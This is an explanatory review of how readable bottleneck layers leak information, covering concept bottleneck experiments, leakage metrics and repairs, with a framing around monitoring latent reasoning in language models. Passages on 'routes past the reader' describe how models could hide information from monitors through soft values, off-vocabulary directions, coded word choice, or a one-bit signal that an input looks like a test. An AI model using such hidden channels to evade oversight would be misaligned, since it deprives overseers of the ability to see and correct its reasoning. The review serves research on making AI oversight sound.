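# Do readable bottlenecks on latent reasoning stay readable under optimization pressure?

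## What a readable bottleneck is and how it can leak

A legibility bottleneck is a layer in an AI model that all of the model's later computation must pass through and that people should be able to read. Designers add these layers because modern models do nearly all their work on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to people. In concept bottleneck models, which are mostly image classifiers, the layer holds named features such as "black wings". In language models, it can hold weighted mixtures of words, single words, or paragraphs of English. Training mostly rewards right answers, so if a layer can help produce them by carrying information its labels don't cover, training pushes it to do so, though how far is an open question.

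### From words to vectors and back

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a step called *embedding*. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector is a list of 768 numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the vector, mixing in information from earlier positions in the text. The vector at any stage is called an *internal vector* (also "hidden state" or "activation"), and its individual numbers have no agreed meaning in English.

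At the top of the stack, the model has to turn its final internal vector back into words. It multiplies the vector by a matrix called the *unembedding*, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. *Softmax* turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that every number is positive and the total is one. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, writes this as p = softmax(W_U h/τ), where h is the final vector, W_U is the unembedding, and τ is a temperature that sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high. The model then picks one token, usually by a random draw, adds it to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the realm of tokens the verbal space and the realm of vectors the latent space.

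*Chain of thought* is the text a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore argues that a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass must pass intermediate results through the text.

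*Latent reasoning* removes that requirement. In Coconut, a design that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds its final internal vector straight back as the next input, as if it were the embedding of a real word, but "no word was ever selected", as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) puts it. This is attractive because much of a written argument is grammar and connecting words, and choosing one word discards the other candidates, whereas a vector can in principle hold several possible next steps at once. But *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a paper on detecting misaligned reasoning in models of this kind, says such vectors have "no inherent textual interpretation".

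### Why overseers want a bottleneck

If everything downstream depends only on readable content, a person who has read that content has seen everything the answer can depend on. They can also edit it, for example by switching "black wings" from yes to no, and check that the prediction changes as it should. Readability already has practical benefits for language models. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that cheating on a task often shows up only in the chain of thought, and that monitors with access to it do much better than monitors without.

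Whether a layer counts as readable can greatly change estimates of how much hidden serial computation a model can do. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of tokens and refines it over repeated passes. Each pass gives the next one the draft plus one vector per position, an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. Engels and colleagues computed a bound on the model's *opaque serial depth*, the longest run of consecutive computation that passes through no readable point. The bound was 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model when they counted the vectors as unreadable, and 1.1 times when they counted them as readable.

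The researchers compressed the vectors by keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only tokens above 3 percent probability, and levelling out the rest. Benchmark scores stayed about the same. Most tokens above the 3 percent threshold were guesses at the final token in that position or a neighbouring one. This is about the best evidence for a readable layer at present, but it covers only one training recipe, and Engels and colleagues warn that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes could make such states much more opaque.

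Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a layer is readable. One is to test whether its contents are enough to answer questions about what the model was doing. The other is to look at its training history, since a layer that learned to imitate human writing should use words roughly as people do, though this argument weakens as training adds other incentives. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the training-history idea into a rule for classifying designs before training starts. A readable layer must begin as an output of a model pre-trained on human-understandable material, must not gain outputs beyond that vocabulary, and must not come to hold some other type of data. Coconut and mixtures of tokens fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning on written reasoning passes even where it makes the text illegible in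 practice, so passing does not show that the text is still readable after training. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately to keep the rule precise and easy to apply.

### Leakage in bits

Leakage is information in a bottleneck that later computation can use but that the bottleneck's stated meaning does not account for. Information theory makes this exact. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y in bits; a fair coin has one bit. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. Write C for the stated content, Ĉ for what the layer actually passes on, and Y for the result. Then

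I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Leakage is how much better someone who already knows the stated content can predict the result when they also see the raw values. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) define it this way in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*.

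Suppose a classifier must tell crows from ravens, which appear equally often, and its readable layer has a single entry, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so C is always "yes" and leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. But the layer passes on a probability, Ĉ. If, after training, Ĉ is 0.93 for every crow and 0.98 for every raven, the later component can separate them perfectly, so H(Y | Ĉ, C) is zero and the leakage is one bit. An overseer sees a confident, correct "black wings" for both species.

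Accuracy on the stated content therefore doesn't prevent leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point that the usual training objective requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. A component could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

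Leakage, measured as I(Y; Ĉ | C), can be no larger than I(Y; X | C), because the model computes Ĉ from the input X and so Ĉ cannot contain more information about Y than X does. This upper bound is zero only when the stated content covers everything in the input that bears on the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are almost never this complete, that preventing leakage then reduces accuracy, and that some leakage is benign if human corrections still work. He adds that with an incomplete list even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. This is a strong argument about accuracy but a weaker one about oversight, because a reader can still see everything a leak-free model's answer rests on, even if a poor concept list makes that answer wrong.

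Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict Y from C and another to predict Y from C and Ĉ together, then taking the gap between their losses. In a few of their runs the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true value and reflects noise in the method. A classifier too weak to find the signal will also make the leakage look small. English text is harder still, because nobody has a list of labels that captures exactly what a paragraph means, so the formula only defines what we would like to know.

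### Three conditions

Leakage needs spare capacity in the channel, a training signal that rewards using it, and a later component that learns to read it.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how extra information leaks into the readable layer. This information lowers the training loss because the final component can use it, and concept accuracy can stay high while this happens. When the format can hold more than the labels need, such as a probability where the label is only yes or no, models generally use the extra capacity.

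Early in training, the value passed through the bottleneck varies slightly from input to input, and some of that variation happens to correlate with the right answer. The later component gives that correlation a little weight because doing so lowers the loss. Gradient descent, which changes every adjustable number in the model in the direction that reduces the loss, then enlarges the variation because bigger differences are easier to use. Over many updates, the variation becomes a code that carries information about the answer. Nobody designs this code, and the model doesn't need to intend to hide anything. Makonnen and colleagues class leakage as a form of shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to settle on whatever signal predicts the answer.

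Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a tissue sample, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the listed features captures, so training can encode signs of spread in the number labelled as the grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

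Without a usable training signal, a model does not learn to use the capacity of its latent channel. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on school arithmetic with latent reasoning steps and scored it only on the final answer. The latent versions did no better than a model that answered directly. The gradient was strong at the first latent step but faded over steps two to six, so the model never learned to put anything useful in most of the channel. Supervising the intermediate steps with written solutions restored performance. Accuracy also rose with the amount of written reasoning that a separate decoder could recover from the latent vectors, which shows that a channel can carry useful information and still be readable.

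How directly the training signal reaches the layer also matters. Gradients flow through continuous vectors and can reshape them in any direction that helps the next layer, but they do not flow through the random sampling of a token. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning instead samples texts and reinforces the ones that score well, and those texts come from a distribution that started out as human writing. Sheffield and colleagues identify gradients through a layer as an especially likely reason for it to become hard to monitor.

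### How much a token and a vector can hold

A GPT-2 token is one of 50,257 possible tokens, so it carries at most log₂ 50,257 bits, or about 15.6. The vector the model computes it from has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, which gives it a nominal capacity of 24,576 bits, about 1,570 times as much.

Both figures are upper limits, and the vector's is much looser. Real text stays well under 15.6 bits a token because grammar and meaning rule out most continuations. For the vector, Chen and colleagues count only the bits per number that survive noise, and *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing what AI agents read, counts only the coordinates that vary usefully and the values that remain distinguishable. Later layers erase differences in the last digits of a number, and a distinction carries no usable information if no later component has learned to read it.

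Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between a vector's nominal and usable capacity in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. They tuned a separate vector for each text. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, uses vectors of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, which gives a nominal capacity of 32,768 bits. With one vector, the model could reproduce 512 tokens of a book with 99 percent accuracy. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,100 to 2,300 bits, or 6 to 7 percent of the nominal capacity. This amount barely changed when the text was a string of random words.

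Even that took a separate search for every text. Encoders that produce a vector without such a search had losslessly compressed only about ten tokens per vector, which is at most 170 bits with Llama's vocabulary. A vector that a model passes to itself during reasoning probably holds closer to 170 bits than 2,000, though training aimed at the channel could raise that amount.

Even a narrow channel is not guaranteed to be readable, because a hidden message can be very short. Signaling whether an input looks like a test takes one bit. A thousand GPT-2 tokens have a nominal capacity of 15,600 bits, and a plain reading of the text uses only part of it, so the rest could carry hidden information.

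### The routes past the reader

*Soft values* allow the leak in the crow and raven example. The layer passes on a probability, the overseer reads it as a yes, and the later component uses its exact value. Mixtures of words can leak in the same way, since the weights on the unlikely words can vary without changing which word has the highest weight.

*Off-vocabulary directions* are directions in a latent model's internal space that barely affect the output of the unembedding matrix. They matter when the model feeds its full vectors back in and an overseer reads those vectors through the unembedding. A change along one of these directions leaves the overseer's list of likely words almost the same, but the next pass through the model uses the entire vector and may respond strongly to the change.

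In *coded use of discrete symbols*, a model hides information in its choice of symbols, so it doesn't need decimals. For example, it can write "so" in one situation and "therefore" in another, and the sentence reads the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can support hidden coding of this kind that no monitor could detect, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do it would eventually succeed. They also cite experiments in which models that were only prompted to evade a monitor struggled to do so on tasks that required written reasoning.

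Finally, *computation that never reaches the bottleneck* can affect the answer even when the layer itself is clean. Some concept models include a side channel by design, a second path from the input to the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga describes this as a pragmatic response to incomplete concept lists. In a language model, the equivalent is the computation the layers do between one written token and the next. Critics of the architecture of OpenAI's Astra worried about how much of this computation there could be.

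## Concept bottleneck models with soft probabilities

Concept bottleneck models are the easiest readable layers to check for leakage, because every entry in the layer is named and people have labelled its correct value for the training images. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any image classifier into one. They resized one layer to hold one number per concept, then trained those numbers to match the concept labels. The network up to this layer is the *concept encoder*, g, which maps an image x to concept values ĉ = g(x). The rest is the *label predictor*, f, which maps those values to the model's answer, ŷ = f(ĉ).

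Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical features such as bone spurs. The other was to name the species in 11,788 bird photographs from the CUB dataset, which has 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

Training uses a concept loss, L_C, which measures how far the concept values are from the human labels, and a task loss, L_Y, which measures how far the final answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways.

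| Training | What shapes the encoder | What the predictor learns from | Does the task loss reach the encoder? | Error on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C | True concept labels | No | 24.0% |
| Sequential | L_C, then frozen | The encoder's outputs | No | 24.3% |
| Joint | L_Y + λL_C | The encoder's outputs | Yes | 19.9% |

In joint training, the weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with no meaningful concepts, and as λ grows, it approaches the sequential model.

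An ordinary network got 17.5 percent of the species wrong, so joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding the bottleneck. It didn't seem to make the concepts less accurate, since all three versions got only about 3 percent of them wrong. But on the X-rays, when Koh and colleagues set λ very low and then replaced the model's concept values with the true ones, its error went up slightly. That shouldn't happen if the predictor uses the concepts as labelled.

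All of these encoders produce *soft* values. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder computes a raw score z, called a logit, and the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. In the sequential and joint bird models, the predictor received the logits. When Koh and colleagues gave the predictor probabilities instead in a joint model, the species error rose to 22.4 percent, but corrections to the concepts worked better.

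### Odd and even digits without the right concepts

If leakage came only from the task loss reshaping the encoder, sequential training would prevent it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) tested this with a concept layer that should have been useless for its task, classifying handwritten digits as odd or even. The layer had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The correct value for both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. Half of the remaining images were odd, so a predictor using only the concepts' stated meanings would have an expected accuracy of 50 percent.

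The encoder was trained on the concept labels alone and then frozen, and the predictor was then trained on the encoder's two probabilities. The model classified 69 percent of the test images correctly.

The information came from differences among the images. Mahinpei and colleagues computed the images' first principal component, the single direction along which they vary most. An image's position along this direction is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" output and −0.67 with the "is a 5" output. The encoder had learned to predict "no" every time, but the probabilities it produced still varied with the image's appearance.

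Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the parity test with a predictor that finds the three training examples with the closest concept values. This rules out a badly trained neural predictor as the explanation for the results. Accuracy was 67.3 percent with probabilities and 50.5 percent when they rounded the probabilities to yes or no. With no digits removed, the accuracies were 64.2 and 59.6 percent, respectively. In that case, a predictor that uses only whether the image shows one of the two named digits should score about 60 percent, because those digits make up a fifth of the images and it can only guess the parity of the rest.

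The leak shrank from about 17 percentage points to about 5 once the encoder had real examples of its concepts. The original experiment is good evidence that sequential models leak, but it probably overstates how much a normal sequential model leaks.

### Why a probability carries more than a yes or no

A classifier decides whether an image is a 4 by placing a boundary in the space of possible images. In the simplest encoder, the score is z = w·x + b, where x is the image's pixel values, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The image counts as a 4 when z is above zero. Its distance from the boundary is |z|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every image, the size of z is proportional to this distance, and the sign of z shows which side of the boundary the image is on. In a deep network, the same holds when x is the last internal vector before the score.

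The sigmoid preserves the information about this distance because it gives different scores different probabilities. A predictor can recover the score z from the probability p with z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Rounding p to yes or no removes the distance and leaves only the side of the boundary.

Suppose an encoder trained on all ten digits gives a picture of a 0 a probability of 0.02 of being a 4, and a picture of a 9 a probability of 0.20, because a 9 looks more like a 4. Both probabilities mean "not 4", but their log-odds are −3.89 and −1.39, so the 0 is 2.8 times as far from the decision boundary as the 9. If other 0s and 9s get similar values, a predictor trained to tell odd from even can learn to answer "even" near 0.02 and "odd" near 0.20, and it will be right about both pictures.

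The trained predictor uses the 0.20 as a clue to which digit is in the picture, even if the number is also a valid estimate of the probability of a 4. A predictor that used it only as that probability would give the opposite answers. A 4 is even, and so are four of the other nine digits. If all digits are equally common, the probability of an even digit is p + (1 − p) × 4/9, where p is the probability of a 4. This is 46 percent for the picture of the 0 and 56 percent for the picture of the 9, so that predictor would classify the 0 as odd and the 9 as even, and get both wrong.

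The example also shows how correcting a concept value can make the answer wrong. An overseer sees that the 9 is clearly not a 4 and lowers the value for "4" from 0.20 to 0.02. That value is now more accurate, but the answer changes from "odd" to "even". *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure intervention harm and reports more of it when the concept list was incomplete.

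Each score gives the predictor one coordinate of the image, so a layer with k concepts gives it up to k coordinates. The concepts' names don't affect how much these coordinates reveal about where the image lies. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random planes through image space, and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image fell on. They again trained the encoder first and the odd-or-even predictor afterwards.

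| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels got 99 percent accuracy. With 100 meaningless concepts, the soft layer passed on most of the information the task needed. This suggests that a longer list of concepts won't remove leakage, at least when the predictor learns from soft values. High accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts are related to the task.

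The form of the concept outputs affects how easily a predictor can use the leaked information. In another sequentially trained toy model, the true concept labels allowed 74.5 percent accuracy. A predictor that received raw scores reached 95.9 percent, and one that received sigmoid outputs reached 89.5 percent. The sigmoid shrinks differences between scores far from the boundary (−8 and −10 become 0.0003 and 0.00005), which makes them harder to learn from.

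In a sequential model, the task loss never updates the encoder, but learning the concepts produces a usable code in the concept values as a by-product. Optimization pressure doesn't have to create this code, because training the predictor is enough to find it.

### What the task loss adds

An experiment by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, gives a rough idea of how much of the leak comes from the task loss. They trained models to grade the knee X-rays through a layer with just one of the ten clinical features. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" to predict the grade from that feature's true value. They measured root mean square error, a typical size for a model's mistakes, on grades from 0 to 3.

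For one of the features, the error was 0.80 for the oracle, 0.75 for the sequential model and 0.44 for the joint model. Across all ten features, tested one at a time, errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles and from 0.44 to 0.50 for the joint models. A joint model with all ten features had an error of 0.42, so a joint model with one number, labelled as a single clinical feature, was nearly as accurate as one with the entire layer.

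The sequential models did slightly better than the oracle on nine of the ten features, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other, though Margeloiu and colleagues described the two as performing about equally well. This fits what Mahinpei and colleagues found soon afterwards, but leakage may not account for all of the difference, since a finely graded estimate of a feature can legitimately carry more information about severity than a coarse label. The joint models' advantage is much too large to explain this way. On this task, most of the leakage came from letting the task loss reach the encoder.

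Independent training avoids the problem by training the predictor on true labels. The encoder's outputs still vary with distance from the boundary, but the predictor had no chance to learn what those variations mean. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. However, it made more errors than joint training on the bird dataset. The sequential model did no better, so the extra errors come from keeping the task loss away from the encoder, not from training the predictor on true labels.

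### Spare dimensions and concept whitening

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested two repairs that keep joint training. The first added unlabelled entries to the layer. These were meant to hold any information that the task requires but the concept list lacks, so that the named entries would encode only their own concepts.

The experiment used a toy dataset with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of them are true. The concept layer included only the first two. When those two agree, they determine the answer, and when they disagree, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so their true values allow at most 75 percent accuracy. The jointly trained model got over 90 percent across a range of low λ values. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for the true concepts.

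The missing concept had leaked into the named entries, each of which predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a spare entry lowered this only to 0.68–0.69, and the spare entry did not consistently match the missing concept across runs. This is not very surprising, since the joint loss does not penalize leakage into the named entries. Some mixing remained even when the layer had all three concepts, with each entry predicting the other two at an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

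The other repair was concept whitening, a method from 2020 that removes correlations between a layer's dimensions and rotates the layer so that each named concept lines up with one dimension. Mahinpei and colleagues used it in a model that judged whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left "is a 3" unlabeled. Most runs failed to align both concepts well, so they examined one that succeeded and passed the standard purity checks. A small network could still recover any of the three concepts from any single dimension of the layer with over 95 percent accuracy.

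There are two reasons for this. First, each "dimension" in this kind of image model is a grid of values covering the picture. The purity checks reduce the grid to one number, while the rest of the model can use all of it. Second, removing correlation doesn't make two quantities independent. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

The leak also made the model's explanation misleading. The concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the task, but the final layer gave their dimensions weights of 0.874 and 0.056. A person reading those weights would conclude that the first concept mattered far more than the second.

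### What concept predictors attend to

Margeloiu and colleagues examined what the encoder bases a concept value on, rather than what the predictor gets out of it. They made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for the bird models. The "wing pattern" maps highlighted the whole bird, and the "leg colour" maps didn't highlight the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so keeping the task loss away from the encoder didn't fix it. They cautioned that saliency methods may not suit this kind of model.

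*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) used more direct tests, which changed parts of the input irrelevant to a concept and measured how much the concept's value moved. One test searched for the most disruptive change, another compared real examples that shared the concept but differed elsewhere, and a third covered up regions belonging to other concepts. Many common models failed, even on datasets with no misleading correlations.

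Raman and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate problem from leakage. An encoder can use the wrong part of the image and still pass on only a yes or no. But each problem can make the other worse. An encoder that uses the whole bird to judge its wing has much more information available to leak.

On the bird dataset, the labels encourage this. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same 112 labels. An encoder can therefore predict every concept label correctly by recognizing the species and outputting its usual attributes, even those hidden in the photograph.

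*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the species-level labels agree with annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time, yet a standard joint model matched the species-level labels about 95 percent of the time. To get that far above 82 percent, a model has to predict attributes that are not visible in the photograph.

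They then tested how well the concepts predict the species. Classifiers given the annotators' labels for each photograph identified the species at most 37.5 percent of the time. When they trained an encoder on species-level concept labels, with no task loss, a simple classifier identified the species from its concept scores 72 percent of the time. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, so 37.5 percent is a rough reference rather than a ceiling, but the gap is still large.

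Rounding the scores to yes or no left the figure at about 73 percent, so this information was in the pattern of yeses and noes rather than in the decimals. A "yes" for "curved beak" had come to mean something like "belongs to a species with a curved beak". Distance from a boundary explains the parity experiment well, but it can't be the main explanation here.

Saralajew and colleagues next restricted the encoder to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so that no concept score could depend on the whole bird. Species accuracy from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, close to the reference. Adding the task loss raised it to 55 percent but lowered concept accuracy from 90 to 71 percent. Switching to the patch-based network may have changed more than the field of view, so the narrower view may not explain the whole fall in species accuracy. The comparison with and without the task loss avoids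 this problem because it used the same patch-based network both times.

Even with small patches, the encoder often used the wrong one. When it was trained on species-level labels, scores for head attributes peaked near the correct part of the head in 80 percent of cases, but scores for body attributes peaked near the correct part of the body in only 18 percent. The encoder mostly inferred body, wing and tail attributes from the head, where species are easiest to tell apart. Training on labels for individual photographs instead gave 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body.

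### Measuring task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Researchers distinguish two kinds of leakage in these models. *Task leakage* is extra information about the final answer, and *inter-concept leakage* is extra information about the other concepts.

Makonnen and colleagues measure only the first, using the conditional mutual information I(Y; Ĉ | C). They tested their estimate on synthetic data in which they could control the amount of leakage. The estimate rose and fell with the leakage in nearly all of their setups, though how steadily depended on the classifiers they used to compute it. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, and random forests were the least. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, also with synthetic data, leakage fell as λ rose.

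Parisini and colleagues measure both kinds, one concept at a time. Their score for task leakage in concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)/H(Y)).

The first term is the fraction of uncertainty about the answer that is removed by knowing the model's value for the concept. The second is the fraction removed by knowing the true value. In the crow and raven example, the model's value for "black wings" removes all of the uncertainty and the true value removes none, so the score is 1.

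For inter-concept leakage between concepts i and j, the score is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

The subtraction matters because real concepts overlap. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so the two values should share some information, and only the excess counts as leakage. Averaging over concepts or pairs gives one score of each kind for the whole model.

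The two approaches to task leakage can disagree. Suppose the value for "black wings" also encodes whether the beak is hooked, and "hooked beak" is already on the list. Parisini and colleagues' task score rises because "black wings" now carries more information about the species than it should. The conditional measure doesn't change, because the true concepts already include whether the beak is hooked. Conversely, two concept values might reveal the answer only in combination, which the conditional measure can detect but a score that takes concepts one at a time will miss. The single-concept score can also miss a leak when the model predicts a concept badly, because the information the value has lost about its own concept offsets some of what it has gained. The conditional measure is closer to what an overseer of the whole layer wants to know, and the single-concept scores help show which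 entries to distrust.

Parisini and colleagues compared their leakage scores with how models perform when people correct the concepts. In one comparison, they trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had concept and answer accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers swapped in the true concept values, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts from the start, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models even though the usual accuracy figures did not.

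Across eight datasets, the task leakage score correlated with this shortfall at between 0.49 and 0.84, and the inter-concept leakage score at between 0.41 and 0.86. The correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets for task leakage and on five for inter-concept leakage. Parisini and colleagues take this as a sign that training mainly favours storing information about the answer, as one would expect if the task loss is driving the leakage.

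They also used the scores to see what makes leakage worse. Stronger concept supervision reduced it, but the scores levelled off above zero, and when λ went above about 10 some models leaked more again or failed to learn the task. Logits leaked more than probabilities even at the best setting of λ. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared, and using a linear predictor on a task too complicated for it increased leakage in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a linear predictor to make the model easier to understand, but if it is too simple to combine the concepts properly, training can move some of that work into the concept values, where nobody can see it.

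A model can also get a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, computed both leakage scores for several designs, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for inter-concept leakage. ProbCBM, a variant that represents uncertainty about each concept, scored about twice as high on the first and about three times as high on the second. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002 and zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

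## Hard concept bottlenecks and other repairs

The obvious way to stop a layer from leaking information through the decimals of its concept probabilities is to remove the decimals. A *hard* concept bottleneck converts each probability to a yes or a no, usually by rounding at 0.5, and passes only that to the label predictor. The predictor is normally trained on the true concept labels instead of the encoder's probabilities, so the task loss never reaches the encoder. In the parity experiment, rounding brought accuracy back down to chance, the level expected without leakage.

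The loss in accuracy depends on how much the concept list leaves out. Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept 45 of the 112 bird concepts and compared several models with the same kind of label predictor. The hard model, whose predictor received yes-or-no concept values, named the right species 56.1 percent of the time. Using probabilities from an equally accurate concept encoder raised this to 65.2 percent, and joint training raised it to 72.3 percent. An ordinary network reached 84.4 percent. The gap between the hard and joint models was wider on handwritten digits described by six coarse shape measurements, such as length and slant. The hard model scored 46.3 percent and the joint model 98.2 percent, even though the joint model's concepts were less accurate.

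Anyone who cares mainly about accuracy therefore has a good reason not to round. Most other repairs are meant to recover some of the lost accuracy while keeping extra information out of the named concepts.

### Predicting concepts one after another

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the hard model's lower accuracy to missing concepts and to an encoder that predicts each concept separately.

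Their hard model doesn't round at 0.5. It draws 200 complete yes-or-no lists at random using the encoder's probabilities, gives each list to the predictor, and averages the answers:

p(y|x) = E_{c∼p(c|x)}[p(y|c)].

The predictor learned only from true labels, so a value of 0.20 affects the answer only as a 20% chance that the concept is present.

Separate draws cause trouble when concepts exclude each other. Suppose a photograph leaves the encoder evenly split between "hooked beak" and "curved beak", and a bird can have only one of them. A quarter of the lists will contain both and another quarter will contain neither, and the predictor has never seen either combination. Havasi and colleagues fixed this with an *autoregressive* encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and takes the values it has already drawn into account:

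p(c|x) = ∏ₖ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

Once it has drawn "hooked", it can make "curved" very unlikely.

They tested the design on the birds and on hospital records. The hospital model had to give patients a warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In the table, "all concepts right" means the model got every concept right for a given case.

| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right |
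|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

With λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never got all 112 bird concepts right, but it still identified the species correctly 82.1 percent of the time. The autoregressive model came within a point of the best joint model. It also did best on both datasets when the researchers corrected concepts by hand, while corrections made the sequential and joint soft models worse.

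Leakage doesn't explain all of the improvement on birds. The independent soft model and the plain hard model both trained their encoders on concept labels alone, so leakage can't explain why the hard model got all the concepts right 20 points more often. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, and its label predictor was a two-layer network instead of a linear one. In the hospital task, where both models trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

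The autoregressive model's two bird scores, 81.4 and 81.7 percent, are also suspiciously close. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, and no two species have the same set, so getting all 112 right amounts to naming the species. An encoder that receives its earlier outputs as input may identify a species early and predict the remaining labels from it. That makes the concepts more accurate but may make them a worse guide to what is visible in the photograph.

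Corrections take more work in this design, because the model may already have drawn values that conflict with them. It therefore draws lists with the corrected values held fixed, then weights each list by how probable the corrected values were given the values drawn before them. If a person changes "curved beak" to yes, lists that already contain "hooked beak" get almost no weight. Training is also slower. One pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds instead of 27, and one pass through the bird data took 83 instead of 51.

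### Rounding before averaging

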